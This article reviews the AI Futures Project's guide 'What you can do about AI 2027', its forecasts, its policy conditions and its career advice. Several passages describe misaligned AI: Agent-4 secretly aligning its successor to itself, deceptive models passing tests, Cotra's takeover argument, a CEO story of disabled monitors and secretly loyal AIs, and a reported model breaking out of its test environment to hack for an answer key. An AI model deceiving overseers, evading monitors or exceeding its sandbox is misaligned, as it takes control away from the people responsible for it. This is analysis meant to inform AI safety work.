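# "What you can do about AI 2027": the AI Futures Project's advice to its readers

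## The guide and the scenario it responds to

The AI Futures Project is a small research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that forecasts the development of artificial intelligence and its effects. Its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, published a blog post in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, about how AI might develop up to 2026. He got many things wrong but foresaw training runs that cost $100 million and American controls on chip exports. OpenAI later hired him, and he resigned in 2024. According to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, he refused to sign an agreement not to disparage the company, and refusing cost him millions of dollars in equity.

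*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the project's best-known work, came out on 3 April 2025. It tells the story of the next few years in dated episodes centred on a fictional company, OpenBrain. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 people. About a million people visited its website in the first few weeks. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance had read the scenario.

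### AI 2027 and its two endings

AI R&D automation, the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems, is central to the plot. OpenBrain trains its models mainly to help with its own research. By early 2026 in the story, its algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI help, so one week of work yields what would otherwise take a week and a half. A model from January 2027 triples the pace. Each model speeds up work on the next, which leads to an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast progress once AI systems do most AI research themselves.

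Even in the story, the multiplier has limits. It applies only to algorithms, which account for about half of current AI progress, according to the scenario. The other half comes from compute, the computing power used to train and run AI. A large multiplier also means the available ideas run out sooner. If human researchers would hit diminishing returns after five to ten years, AIs working a hundred times faster would hit them in about three to five weeks.

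Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the team's forecast as a readable story, gave the dates in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In the scenario, AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and becomes artificial general intelligence (AGI), able to do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. By early 2028 it is superintelligent, meaning much better than the best humans at virtually every intellectual task. China steals the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of the leading American model, and the arms race that follows pushes both countries to cut corners on safety.

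The two endings differ on alignment, which means making an AI system's goals the ones its developers or users intend. OpenBrain's best model, Agent-4, is misaligned. In the race ending, Agent-4 aligns its successor, Agent-5, to itself. There is no visible catastrophe at first, but humanity loses control of its future in 2027 and is extinct by 2030. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) recounts that in the slowdown ending, OpenBrain discovers the misalignment and shuts Agent-4 down. People survive, but few hold power. The AI Futures Project's *Our first project* called this ending "utopia (sort of)", while Rodriguez and Cox, introducing the project's later work, called it an irreversible concentration of power.

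The front page of AI 2027 describes the scenario's aim as predictive accuracy and disclaims any recommendation, so neither ending is advice. That left readers who believed the scenario without guidance on how to respond. A software developer from a poor country commented on the project's announcement to ask whether he should "just lie down and die". Another reader, on a discussion forum, suggested holding Nvidia shares and moving to the United States, because the benefits of the slowdown ending would fall mainly there. Those steps would change only the reader's own odds. The same reader also suggested publicising the scenario so that politicians would press for a slowdown, which would change other people's odds too.

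### The guide

The project answered on 28 June 2025 with a blog post, *What you can do about AI 2027*. The post mostly uses "we", but the project lists Eli Lifland as its sole author, so the forecast a footnote describes as "my" forecast is his. Lifland is one of the scenario's five authors and ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the forecasting programme at RAND, an American policy research institute.

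The guide begins with advice on attitude and then sketches a world that is ready for an intelligence explosion. It has only a few lines for people in government or at AI companies, advising them to steer toward that world until the project's next publication offers detailed recommendations. For everyone else, it provides a reading list, a survey of kinds of professional work with places to apply, and a short section on what people can do outside a job. Most of the guide refers readers to other organisations, with little argument about which option matters most.

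### Urgency without certainty

Under his first heading, Lifland tells readers to act with urgency but not certainty. He writes, "We may only have 2 years left before humanity's fate is sealed!" But the team was uncertain about its timelines, which are forecasts of when AGI or a similar milestone will arrive. Their median timelines, the dates by which each forecaster gave it a 50% chance, ranged from 2028 to 2032, with Kokotajlo near the early end. Although Lifland warned that only two years might remain, his own median was the latest, at roughly 2032, and he gave AGI a 15–20% chance of arriving by 2027.

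Forecasters whose median date for AGI is later than 2027 can still set a scenario in that year if they consider it the most likely single year (the mode). AGI could be decades away but cannot arrive in the past, so more than half of the total probability can fall after the most likely year. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's mode was 2027 and his median was later. Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast case.

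How Lifland's forecast should affect a person's plans depends on when that person can start. On his figures, a policy researcher who could change jobs in July 2025 faces roughly a one-in-six chance that AGI arrives within two and a half years. In that case, only work she begins almost at once can matter. If AGI comes later, she has lost little by starting early. The one-in-six chance is therefore reason enough for her to change jobs, provided that she could do the new job well.

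For a student who graduates in mid-2029, a straight line between Lifland's two figures, about 17% by the end of 2027 and 50% by the middle of 2032, puts the chance of AGI before graduation at a little under 30%. Finishing the degree then looks sensible, since the student has about a 70% chance of starting work before AGI exists. On Kokotajlo's median of 2028, AGI is more likely than not to arrive before graduation, and the case for finishing is weaker. The guide advises people in this position to consider preparing for AGI after 2027, and adds that progress may slow in the 2030s if AGI has not arrived by then. The student could also hedge with part-time work or reading now, which is a much smaller sacrifice than leaving university.

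### The rule against extreme actions

Directly after the warning about two years, Lifland asks readers not to "pursue extreme uncooperative actions" or do anything that seems very bad on common-sense ethical views.

He gives no argument for the rule, but the guide needs it. A reader who accepts that everyone may die by 2030 could calculate that if sabotage or violence lowered the chance of extinction by even a tiny fraction, the expected number of lives saved would far outweigh the harm. That calculation is unreliable. The guide has just described its most basic input, the date, as uncertain by many years. The effect of a violent act on AI development is even harder to estimate, and could easily be the opposite of what the attacker wants. Nearly everything else in the guide depends on trust between researchers, companies, governments and the public, including coordination between the United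 States and China. An attack by someone who cited the scenario would damage that trust and discredit the people trying to build it.

In principle, a rule that holds whatever the stakes will sometimes forbid the right act, as a strict consequentialist could object. But a person who wrongly concludes that a terrible act is necessary feels just as sure as one who concludes it rightly, so a rule that readers could suspend on their own estimate of the stakes would not stop someone who is mistaken. The test of common-sense ethics avoids this problem by relying on a judgement that most people share. Its limits are vague because "extreme" and "uncooperative" are not defined, but it plainly rules out violence and allows lawful protest and lobbying.

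### How the forecasts have moved

The forecast dates behind the guide changed over time. In January 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead published a history of their medians in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, partly because newspapers had exaggerated the change by comparing the old mode with new medians. The table combines that history with the guide and the shift the team announced in April 2026. It also gives the time remaining at each date, treating a date given only as a year as the middle of that year.

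| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's AGI median | Time left | Lifland's AGI median | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (*AI 2027*) | 2028 | 3 years | 2031 | 6 years |
| June 2025 (the guide) | near 2028 | 3 years | about 2032 | 7 years |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 4½ years | 2033 | 8 years |
| November 2025 | about 2030 | 4½ years | 2035 | 9½ years |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | 5 years | January 2035 | 9 years |
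| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | 3 years | about mid-2033 | 7 years |

Lifland attributes the July 2025 change in his forecast to corrections to the team's forecasting model and to evidence of "downlift", meaning that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. He changed his forecast again in November, after early results from a new timelines model, which the project released at the end of December.

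In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* also compared the speed of real progress with the speed in the scenario, with 100% meaning on schedule. The overall figure was about 65%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gave 75%, but seven of them concerned compute, so the graders preferred to weight categories equally. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems fix real software bugs, the best actual score was 74.5%, well short of the 85% the scenario had predicted by mid-2025. The team also judged that AI was speeding up AI research much less than the scenario had supposed. Most of the qualitative predictions held, including that coding agents would be useful but unreliable, although the leading American companies were closer together than in the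 scenario.

The authors graded their own predictions, and some of the qualitative ones were easy. Still, progress at two-thirds of the predicted pace delays the forecast without refuting it. At that pace, the scenario's transition from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in compute and staff shifted that period to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

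The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder, a milestone short of AGI, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The Automated Coder is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their AGI medians also moved earlier by about a year and a half. The main evidence was the time horizon measured by the evaluation nonprofit METR, which is the length of the coding tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete. Kokotajlo now thought it was doubling every four months rather than every five and a half. FutureSearch, a forecasting group whose own dates had been later, observed that the authors had drifted toward its position during 2025 and then "snapped back".

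In August 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier again and added two ways of estimating them, one from AI companies' revenue and one from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In a simplified version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo estimated present uplift at 2, assumed that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and set the Automated Coder at an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028. The result depends heavily on the starting value. A present uplift of 1.04, which he treated as something like a lower bound, moves the date to spring 2030, while the 4 that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey moves it to autumn 2027.

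All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for more confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people chose the inputs to all three and acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favored their existing views. The team also raised its estimate of real progress to 70–90% of the scenario's pace. But it had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions from the calculation, so the change of method may explain part of the increase.

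Kokotajlo's public statements have since become more urgent. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) gave about a 50% chance that companies automate the whole AI research process by the end of 2028. Talking to Patel (2026) on 27 November, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he said this was slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027 alone. On the same podcast, Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher, gave about a 20% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion yields AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040.

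The guide's case for urgency depends on how much time is left. It was weakest between November 2025 and January 2026, when Kokotajlo's median left four and a half to five years and Lifland's left nine to nine and a half. By April 2026 the time left was the same as when the guide appeared ten months earlier. Kokotajlo's autumn figures leave even less, because he expects progress to accelerate once research is automated. The call to act is therefore stronger on his view at the end of 2026 than it was in June 2025. On Erdil's view it rests on a less-than-even chance, though one about as large as the 15–20% Lifland originally based it on.

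The other half of the advice has held up too. Within a year, Kokotajlo moved his median later by about two and a half years and then earlier by a year and a half, which is a good reason not to build a career plan around any one of these dates. Since August, the team has also assumed in its forecasts that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so the forecasts leave out any deliberate slowdown, including the delay to 2040 that the project itself proposed in July 2026.

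## The prepared world the guide aims for

In the AI Futures Project's guide, Lifland sketches a world that could handle an intelligence explosion. It meets six conditions. The public and governments understand that AGI may be near, and outsiders can see how far companies have automated their own research. Companies publish arguments that their systems are safe, and alignment research has plenty of money and staff. No chief executive or president can use AI to seize power, and the United States and China coordinate. Lifland gives each condition a few lines and almost no argument. The reasons appear in other posts the project published in 2025, and most of them start from the same worry, that in the AI 2027 scenario a few people decide for everyone about systems that nobody else can see.

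### An informed public and government

Kokotajlo set out this worry in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, two weeks after the scenario came out. He guessed that companies typically announce a new capability three to nine months after first having it. He expected them to keep AGI secret for longer because they would fear a public backlash, competitors and a shutdown. AGI would also make secrecy easier, since the research would need fewer people. A few dozen employees would judge whether the newest system was aligned, and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which of the employees' concerns to take seriously. In the scenario's race ending, such a group trusts a misaligned system.

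If more people knew what the system could do, someone might catch the mistake. Kokotajlo once opposed openness because he thought announcing milestones would make rivals race harder. He came to believe that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that Chinese spies would learn the secrets whether or not American voters did. He points out that the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He still wanted companies to keep model weights away from terrorists.

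Governments also need time to prepare. The AI Futures Project's 2025 post on the EU's Code of Practice argues that only governments can bind every company at once or negotiate with China. Officials can prepare to do this if they have watched capabilities rise, but not if they first hear of a superhuman AI researcher after it has been built. In the scenario, the leading company may have only weeks to decide whether to hand its computing power to such a system.

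The California and New York laws below were still bills when the project wrote that post. Details of the American laws come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and, for the audits, from the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | Start date | Main duties of large AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days; respect protections for whistleblowers |
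| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| EU, AI Act | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | Under the Code of Practice: model the main threats, bring in outside evaluators, report results to the EU's AI Office and forecast when models will reach the next risk tier |

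The Code is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, but the project expected regulators to scrutinise any company that chose another route. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to request information, demand access to models and recall them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a company up to 3% of its revenue. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, roughly OpenAI's at the end of 2025, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with New York's maximum of $1 million for a first violation.

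European law is weakest against the secrecy Kokotajlo feared. As the project reads the law, a company does not have to report to the AI Office on a model it never places on the European market. The project also predicted that companies would increasingly keep their best models for their own research, and would then care less about European customers and fines.

### Outside sight of automated research

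The second condition concerns those internal models. Lifland wants government agencies and nonprofits to interview top researchers regularly, and companies to report how much AI speeds up their research. The estimates would come from staff surveys and from uplift studies, which compare work done with and without AI. In AI 2027, the intelligence explosion begins inside one company and outsiders see only part of it through released products, so reports of a speed-up would give them earlier warning.

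The closest real example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company for over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free during the work.

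METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. On its main measure, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

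A rough calculation allows a comparison between these numbers and the scenario's. In AI 2027, algorithms account for half of AI progress, so the January 2027 model, which triples the pace of algorithmic progress, doubles the overall pace. If AI caused 80% of a real doubling, it raised the overall pace to 1.8 times its earlier level, which implies a multiplier of about 2.6 on algorithmic progress. That is close to the scenario's January 2027 level, three months early. At the bottom of METR's range, the multiplier is about 1.5, the scenario's level for early 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the result as putting reality several months ahead of AI 2027.

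He also notes that the finding surprised many people. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Anyone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump. If full-time specialists could miss a doubling, the public had little chance of noticing it.

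Readers still cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that redactions existed and to describe how much its findings depended on them. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks too.

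Anthropic's reason conflicts with the view of Kokotajlo, who thought company leaders exaggerate how much disclosure helps rivals. His argument is strongest for China, because he expects it to spy successfully, and weaker for American competitors. It also depends on what a company discloses. A competitor gains little from the number 1.9, but it might gain a lot from knowing which parts of research Anthropic automated and how. Companies could publish the number and show the methods only to officials, which would fit the interviews Lifland proposed. Mowshowitz wants Congress to go further and subpoena Anthropic.

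A company's own estimates are a poor substitute for such access. In a document published in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

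METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, found that a staff survey gave little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and question framing. Earlier METR research had also found that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. The guide's request for surveys is therefore less well founded than its request for interviews and uplift studies.

Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress as a threshold if AI is plausibly the cause. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, judged from METR's report that the company had already crossed this threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Four days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. So one company has voluntarily let outsiders examine its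 work, on terms that let it hide most of the evidence.

### The two forms of safety case

A safety case is a written, evidence-backed argument that a given AI system will not cause catastrophic harm. Lifland wants companies to publish detailed safety cases, governments and outside experts to examine them, and companies to stop developing or deploying better AIs if the case is too weak. He accepts a case that shows the AI is not "adversarially misaligned", meaning that it has no goals that set it against people. He also accepts one that shows the AI's limits would prevent it from putting humanity on a catastrophic path even if it were adversarially misaligned.

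OpenBrain's model Agent-4 is misaligned, so an argument that its goals make it safe would be false, and reviewers would need to notice that. Kokotajlo distinguishes alignment failures that people are free to find and fix from those the system tries to stop them from finding or fixing. A single failure of the second kind can be enough to cause a catastrophe. Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence against such a failure, because a deceptive system would also behave well. Kokotajlo compares AI developers with rocket engineers, who rely on well-understood physics and detailed simulations and still see rockets explode. Nobody has comparable laws for predicting which goals a network will learn in training.

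The argument from limits could look sound for Agent-4 if it covered only direct, immediate harm. But once Agent-4 has aligned its successor, Agent-5, to itself, Agent-5's abilities and autonomy leave humanity in a precarious position. A valid case for Agent-4 therefore has to cover what it could do to Agent-5. Lifland uses this example to explain why he refers to a catastrophic path.

OpenBrain could meet that standard by keeping Agent-4 out of Agent-5's training, but it would lose much of the speed that made Agent-4 valuable. If it let Agent-4 train Agent-5, it would have to show that Agent-5 was not loyal to Agent-4, which is again an argument from goals, now about a more capable system. Once AIs build their successors, a company can rely on the argument from limits only if it accepts slower progress, which a company in a race will be reluctant to do.

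One of the guide's readers suggested requiring the AI to prove its code correct in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs, and rejecting any code that fails. This would help with software that has a precise specification. Another reader replied that safety is too vague to formalise. That objection is decisive for Agent-5, because no one can yet state "has the goals its developers intended" as a theorem.

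The project also wants companies to decide early what evidence they would accept. In its post on the EU's Code, it argues that companies do not yet know which rules will favour them, so they will probably choose more public-spirited rules now than they would later. Near AGI, a company's soaring value would give its chief executive and shareholders a strong reason not to pause.

Early versions of such documents exist. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR (2026) found that the evidence in the equivalent report for Claude Opus 4.6 was generally clear. METR also lists pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on its home page.

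These reviews do not stop a company from going ahead. METR thought the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic went on to release more models, including Claude Opus 5.5. This was not a near-disaster, since METR was criticising the argument and later judged the risk from the July models to be low. But METR's objection did not have the effect that Lifland wants a weak safety case to have.

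### More people working on alignment

With better alignment research, OpenBrain might have given Agent-4 the intended goals, or at least known that it hadn't. Kokotajlo's most concrete proposal is to give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model that a company uses internally. He expected this to put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into safety cases, searches for misalignment and alignment research. Going from 50 insiders to 10,000 outsiders would multiply headcount by 200, but useful work would probably increase by less, because people who can only query a model cannot inspect its internals or change how it is trained. Kokotajlo accepted that bad actors would also learn some things sooner.

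Outside access in 2026 is far below that level. METR has tested the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their internal AI agents, but its team for the acceleration assessment was two and a half people. Lifland sets no budget or headcount for alignment research, so nobody can say exactly how far companies fall short. The closest duty in the EU's Code is to give the staff who manage severe risks "appropriate resources".

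### Barriers to seizing power

Aligned AI carries a different danger, because it does what the people in charge of it want. In the slowdown ending, a small oversight committee gains extreme power. In *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, published by the AI Futures Project in October 2025, Alex Kastner imagined one man taking all of it. Members of the team estimate a 2% to 20% chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator, assuming AI itself does not take over.

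In Kastner's story, OpenBrain's chief executive has a version of Agent-3 that never refuses a request and keeps no logs. He asks whether it could make the company's AIs secretly loyal to him. It could if someone disabled certain monitors and opened certain databases. He already holds many of the permissions, and a few submissive employees grant the rest because he claims to be investigating spies. Copies of Agent-3 then retrain the company's AIs on corrupted data, and Agent-4 later passes the loyalty on to Agent-5. By the time the government sets up an oversight committee, he has effectively won.

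To help prevent a coup, Lifland proposes logging and monitoring every query that a chief executive or president makes. He also proposes publishing the model spec, which is the developer's document on how its models should behave, and the system prompt, which is hidden text that precedes each conversation. Experts would search both for anything that could help a coup.

The AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* argues that companies should publish their AIs' prompts and specs. In 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions, apparently because someone had edited its prompt. A public prompt would expose a crude change like that. A patient manipulator would change the AI through training instead, so the project wants the spec published too. In some of its wargames, the outcome of the struggle for control depends on whether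 the spec requires the AI to obey the chief executive even against its usual ethics. The project would let companies black out dangerous details, such as bomb-making techniques, if they explained why.

A company could publish one spec and train on another. The project relies on fraud law and on someone on the alignment team noticing and blowing the whistle. That works while people do the training, but in Kastner's story AIs do it, and the employees who grant access do not know what the access is for. In that case, the query logs would matter more than the published spec.

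A reader of the guide objected to the logging, asking how anyone could monitor one person without monitoring everyone on the same system, since a leader could use another account. The reader also asked whether the rule would cover every AI that a leader used or only the most powerful. Nobody answered in the comment thread, but Kastner's post contains most of an answer. He calls for tamper-proof oversight of all employees at AGI companies by the time AIs can hide their goals and align their successors. This would mean monitoring more people than the leaders, but only within a company's staff. It could leave out ordinary customers, who cannot retrain a model or switch off its monitors. Kastner also suggests making every sufficiently powerful AI follow the spec, including those used inside the company, so that no unrestricted version is available to misuse.

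In Kastner's scenario, the chief executive succeeds by having the logs and monitors turned off. Kastner therefore wants several independent layers of monitoring, ideally so many that no single person or AI understands the whole system, and a rule that more than one person must approve sensitive access. A president is harder to monitor because he is not a company employee and many of his queries would be secret. Whoever read them would need enough independence to act against him, and Lifland does not say who that would be.

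Publication has progressed further than logging. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025) credited Anthropic and xAI with publishing system prompts and found no such transparency at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta for their frontier systems. But the programmer Simon Willison (2026) called Anthropic the only major lab to publish the prompts of its chat products. The EU's Code has companies give the AI Office the spec and prompt of each new frontier model, so regulators can see them but the public can't. Logging what leaders ask is not among the main duties in any of the four laws.

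### Coordination between the United States and China

The last condition would ease the scenario's arms race, which makes the other safeguards hard to keep. Lifland wants both countries to ensure that nobody develops a model without a strong safety case, and to slow development if safety requires it. Inspectors would enforce the deal, along with checks built into chips.

The project ranks this above transparency. Its post on the EU's Code advises an AGI company first to work with other companies and governments to stop the race, and to treat planning and openness as a fallback. Yet coordination with China has made the least progress of the six. In a reply to a reader, the project acknowledged that many people who would like a deal expect China to move computing power to secret sites, and it promised a plan that would not depend on unverified trust. It published that plan, Plan A, in July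 2026, but the plan is still only a proposal. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as an arms control deal in which the US and China jointly regulate frontier AI, so that each can take the time it needs without fearing that the other will race ahead.

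## Learning, careers and action outside work

Most of the guide's practical advice is about smaller steps, because few of its readers could open an AI company to inspectors or negotiate with China.

### The reading list

Lifland first recommends the AGI episodes of the Dwarkesh Patel and 80,000 Hours podcasts, then three longer works. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner extrapolates trends in compute and algorithms to argue that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2027. He expects automated researchers to compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He wants AI companies to guard their secrets far better, the American government to take charge of AGI development, and the United States to stay ahead of China.

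In the AI Futures Project's guide, Lifland adds that he thinks Aschenbrenner underrates international coordination and the difficulty of alignment. If researchers can align superintelligence fairly easily, as Aschenbrenner expected, it matters most which country builds it first. If alignment is hard, the winner of the race may build a system it can't control, as OpenBrain does in the race ending. Readers persuaded by Aschenbrenner would therefore look for work that lengthens the American lead, while those who share Lifland's doubts would look for work that lets the United States and China both slow down.

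Ajeya Cotra's 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* is about the difficulty of alignment. Cotra imagines a company that trains a very capable model on many tasks and rewards the answers that human raters like. Raters make mistakes, so a model that learns what they will reward scores higher than one that is always honest. Such a model behaves well while people can still correct it. Once many copies do work that people can't follow, seizing control may become the surest way for the model to achieve its goals. This can result from ordinary training, without anyone making an unusual mistake.

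In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo discussed a real incident in which an OpenAI model used unknown software flaws to break out of its test environment and hacked another company in search of an answer key. The incident resembles the early part of this argument, since the model pursued a score by means its developers had not intended. It is weaker evidence for the later part, about seizing control, because cheating on one test doesn't require a long-term goal.

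*AI-Enabled Coups*, published in 2025 by the research group Forethought, covers the kind of takeover that Kastner imagined. Anyone who seizes power today needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse, whereas AI systems that replace them might not.

All three works treat very powerful AI as a serious near-term danger. A footnote lists about a dozen more, including some disagreement. For example, it pairs Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster, with a reply by Paul Christiano, who accepts many of the reasons but is much less pessimistic. People who forecast slower AI progress, such as Erdil, appear mostly in the podcasts. Lifland also suggests taking a course in technical alignment or AI governance, perhaps with a friend.

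### Six kinds of work

Lifland then describes six kinds of work without ranking them. In policy, researchers look for measures that would help and that a government might adopt, both now and during an intelligence explosion, and advocates promote them. Technical researchers develop ways to align AI systems or to control those whose goals are in doubt. Others test what AI systems can do or stage demonstrations, so that officials and the public see the danger before it causes harm. Lifland names Redwood Research, METR and Apollo Research as places to do technical work.

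His third category is AI applications that help people make decisions or coordinate. He names no employer for this work, but Kokotajlo described a good example to 80,000 Hours, a device that nobody has built yet. Chinese auditors would load the device with their own AIs and bring it to an American data centre. The AIs would inspect all the activity there and report only whether it broke the rules, and the auditors would then destroy the device. China would learn whether the Americans were complying without learning their secrets.

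Journalists and other communicators can help the public understand when AGI might come and what it would do. Lifland recommends the Tarbell fellowship for people entering AI journalism.

Information security would keep model weights and algorithmic secrets from spreading. The project has since changed its mind about keeping algorithms secret, and under Plan A companies would publish their architectures and training methods. Kokotajlo still wants the weights protected, for example by giving a data centre a single outgoing cable with too little capacity to carry them. A security engineer who agrees with him would therefore prioritise protecting weights over algorithms.

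Operations, which includes management and general staff work, comes last and gets one sentence, but employers seem to value it more highly. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, told Qureshi (2026) that when his organisation surveyed groups it considers effective, many named operations as their biggest shortage, meaning people who can hire, manage, keep accounts and find offices. Communications was another large gap. The jobs these groups struggle to fill may not be the ones that reduce risk most, but the survey suggests that people without technical skills can help too.

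### Ways in

Several of the entry programmes that Lifland recommended still run. The details below come from Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*, GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* and *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*, tobias h's announcement of the Pivotal fellowship, and MATS, which trains AI safety researchers.

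| Programme | What it offers | Next round |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon Fellowship | A job in Congress, a federal agency or a think tank; base salary from $78,000 to over $190,000 | Applications closed 30 August 2026; jobs start around summer 2027 |
| IAPS AI Policy Fellowship | Three months of policy research or practical policy work; $18,000 or $24,000 | 22 February to 14 May 2027; applications closed |
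| GovAI fellowships | Three months in Washington or London | 18 January to 9 April 2027 |
| Pivotal Research Fellowship | At least 15 weeks of funded research in London | Starts 18 January 2027 |
| MATS | Twelve weeks of research with a mentor; $19,200, plus housing and compute | Applications open 17 December 2026; runs 1 June to 20 August 2027 |

Lifland also lists the ERA Fellowship and a RAND fellowship in technology and security policy.

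Some of these routes are slow compared with Kokotajlo's forecast. A Horizon fellow who applied in August 2026 would start around summer 2027 and finish a first twelve-month term in mid-2028, about six months before the date by which Kokotajlo thinks there is a 50% chance that companies will have automated all AI research. Fellows do policy work during the placement, but anyone counting on influence in a later job may be too late. Horizon has a faster programme for people with government or policy experience.

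More than 90% of Horizon's alumni have gone on to full-time policy or government jobs, and MATS reports that 75% of those who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security. Both programmes choose people who already want such careers, so some would have entered them anyway. Of the AI Futures Project's seven listed staff, Romeo Dean and Brendan Halstead both held the IAPS fellowship, and Halstead also went through MATS.

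### Outside a job

People who can't change jobs can still write or speak in public. Lifland expects this to matter more as AI improves, because there will be more discussion of AI and more at stake. He also recommends open conversations with friends and family. One reader commented on the AI Futures Project's post that he had tried this, but had explained the risks badly and hardened his friends' resistance. He thought people find it very hard to believe that something harmless today will suddenly become catastrophic, and he recommended patience and better ways of explaining the problem.

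Students can join their college's AI safety club or start one. Lifland points out that a high-school student founded Encode, an advocacy group that later received large grants.

### The dispute over activism

This part of the guide has one sentence on organised advocacy, which it says "may also play an important role". A volunteer for PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, argued in the comments for giving it more weight. The volunteer had lobbied state and federal officials, run a local chapter and held a protest while keeping an unrelated day job. The office of the volunteer's representative in Congress credited the volunteer's repeated calls and emails with making it more aware of AI risk.

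Another reader replied that activism over the past 20 years had been at least as likely to make things worse as better. The volunteer answered that PauseAI was careful, and that the caution of people worried about AI had become counterproductive. Neither offered much evidence. The critic cited no cases, and polite responses from a politician's staff are weak support for the volunteer's view, because staff have good reason to be polite to a constituent who keeps calling.

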